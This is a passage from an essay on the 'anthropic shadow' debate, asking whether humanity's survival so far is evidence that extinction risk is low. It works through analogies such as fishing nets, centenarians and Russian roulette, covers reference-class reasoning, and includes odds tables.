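| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one head in 11 coin tosses | 0.54% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

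Survival was 281 times as likely at the lower rate as at the rate that is 5.5 times too high. Someone who takes survival for granted and looks only at the number of eruptions will favour the higher rate. When both survival and the number of eruptions are included, Jack's evidence is exactly as strong as one head in 11 coin tosses.

Thomas explains the match with an analogy. A man tosses a coin repeatedly to find out how often it lands heads. After each head, his dog stays silent with probability *Q* and otherwise barks. The dog never barks. If the man hadn't counted the heads, the silence would suggest there were few. But he counted *k* heads, and the chance of silence is then *Q*^*k* whatever the coin's bias, so he learns nothing more about the bias from the silence. Heads stand for eruptions and barks for fatal ones. Jack has counted the eruptions, so he learns nothing more about how often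 they happen from the fact that none was fatal.

Unlike the dog's owner, Jack wouldn't exist if there had been a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have found a dead planet, so she clearly learns something when she finds a living one. The two can know all the same facts about both planets, including that Jack and Jill both exist. Their knowledge must differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas argues that, given everything else they know, being Jack is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

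### Fishing nets and centenarians

The anthropic shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles a familiar mistake. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and shouldn't conclude that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, it seems we could only ever have observed a past without extinction.

Thomas thinks this comparison is misleading, because we normally assume that the size of a net's holes has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish there, its large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. A long history of life is more like a net designed this way, because how long life lasts depends on how often disasters happen.

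He makes the same point about a man who studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence about the diet if the man chose them because they were 100. It would be impressive evidence if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100.

Thomas also finds the mistake in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. The three researchers worried that a species might need that long to become able to study its own past, in which case every species that asked the question would find it had a long history. Thomas replies that if our species did need that long, surviving those years is still evidence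 that the risk was low. He argues that Tegmark and Bostrom also discarded reassuring evidence by trying to avoid the bias. His method raises their minimum for the average time between sterilising events from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years, at the same level of confidence.

### Whether existence counts as evidence

Both sides can accept this algebra but disagree about whether survivors may treat their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted from the start. Physicists and philosophers face the same question when they ask why the universe suits life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers whether the existence of life supports the view that many histories are real, and acknowledges that its argument works only if life's existence can count as evidence.

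Toby Crisford reached Thomas's conclusion two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a thought experiment about a planet where disasters can turn the sky green instead of killing people. In the comments, Jonas Moss defended the anthropic shadow, arguing that we should consider only the possibilities we could find ourselves in, because we will never observe a world without us. If someone outside the universe discarded every world with a green sky before showing you one, you would learn nothing from seeing a blue sky.

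Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive, then choose whether to switch guns for a second round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, because that is the chance of picking the safer gun at the start. A player who switches has only about one chance in 1,000, because they have to fire the dangerous gun once. Surviving the first round is therefore a reason to keep your gun, which it would not be if you could learn nothing from having survived.

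I think this is a decisive objection to ignoring survival when making decisions, and Moss largely conceded it. He agreed that it looked incoherent to treat existence as certain when estimating the danger but not when choosing what to do. He remained "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence", which is understandable but doesn't help anyone decide which gun to choose.

Surviving something doesn't prove that it is safe. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and announces that it must be safe. A friend might reply that the juggler wouldn't be here if it had gone fatally wrong. Dynomight thinks the friend means that we already have strong reasons to think the hobby is dangerous, and that a few months without an accident don't outweigh them. For the same reason, Dynomight lowers the estimated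 risk of nuclear war only modestly after 62 years without one.

### Many planets and the choice of observers

The best remaining argument for the anthropic shadow is that there may be many inhabited planets. If so, some will survive even if disasters are very common, and observers will live on those planets. We would then be more like the centenarians whom the researcher went looking for.

Whether survivors can learn from having survived depends on how we reason about being one observer among many. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two main methods. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you favour theories that make your existence more likely, which are usually theories with more observers.

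If the Earth is the only inhabited planet, the shadow does not arise under either method. Suppose the annual extinction risk is either 10 percent or 1 percent. Counting only people born so far, every history in which humanity reaches 2026 contains the same number of people, whichever rate is true. Both methods therefore compare the two rates only by how likely each made survival, which favours the lower rate by 2,250 to 1.

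Now suppose that a billion planets have gone through the same 81 dangerous years. About 197,000 survive at the higher rate and 443 million at the lower one, so some observers live just after the dangerous period either way. If the reference class contains only those observers, you were certain to be one of them. The self-sampling assumption then leaves the odds between the two rates even, so the shadow is real.

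But if the class also includes people who lived before the danger began, you might have been one of them. Suppose that on every planet, as many people live before the dangerous period as would live after it if the planet survived. Then 0.02 percent of all observers live after the period at the higher rate, and 31 percent at the lower one. Finding yourself among them favours the lower rate by about 1,560 to 1, which is close to the ordinary answer. The self-indication assumption gives the full 2,250 to 1.

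The shadow therefore requires many planets and a very narrow reference class. Crisford accepts that there may be many planets but thinks the narrow class is arbitrary. It is unclear what it would mean for aliens to live at the "same" point in history as us. He also points out that Bostrom, who helped to name the shadow, rejected the *doomsday argument* for a similar reason. That argument holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all humans. Bostrom objected that it persuades only people who choose a particular reference class.

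Brewer and his co-authors argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If that is right, defenders of the anthropic shadow can't save their argument by choosing a smaller class. But every method has some strange results. The self-indication assumption, for example, can make people very confident that the universe is crowded merely because they exist. Thomas avoids relying on either method. He thinks we should trust known chances in ordinary situations and worry less about what someone with no idea who or where they are should believe.

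### How much the shadow could hide

Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow can hide only catastrophes that leave nobody to remember them. If nuclear wars were frequent, for example, people would probably have survived some of them, and we would know about those.

The next table shows how quickly the effect fades. It compares annual catastrophe rates of 10 percent and 1 percent, given 81 years without a catastrophe, for different chances that humanity would survive each catastrophe. In the last column, survivors treat their existence as given but still count the catastrophes in their past.

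| Chance that humanity survives each catastrophe | Odds for the lower rate, ordinary updating | Odds for the lower rate, if the shadow is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,250 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 2,250 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
| 90% | 2,250 to 1 | 1,080 to 1 |
| 99% | 2,250 to 1 | 2,090 to 1 |

Most of the catastrophes one person might cause belong near the bottom of the table. An event that barely met Bostrom's definition of devastation would leave 85 percent of people alive, and even a nuclear winter that killed 5 billion would leave about 3 billion. The main exception is an engineered plague that killed everyone or nearly everyone.

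The researchers who proposed the shadow were also mostly concerned with other dangers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom focused on natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and noted that deep history generally provides little evidence about dangers people create. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their reassuring limit didn't cover nuclear annihilation or engineered microbes.

Thomas's argument has a similar limit. It lets us use the record we have, but it can't make that record longer or more relevant, and AI has been widely used for only four years.
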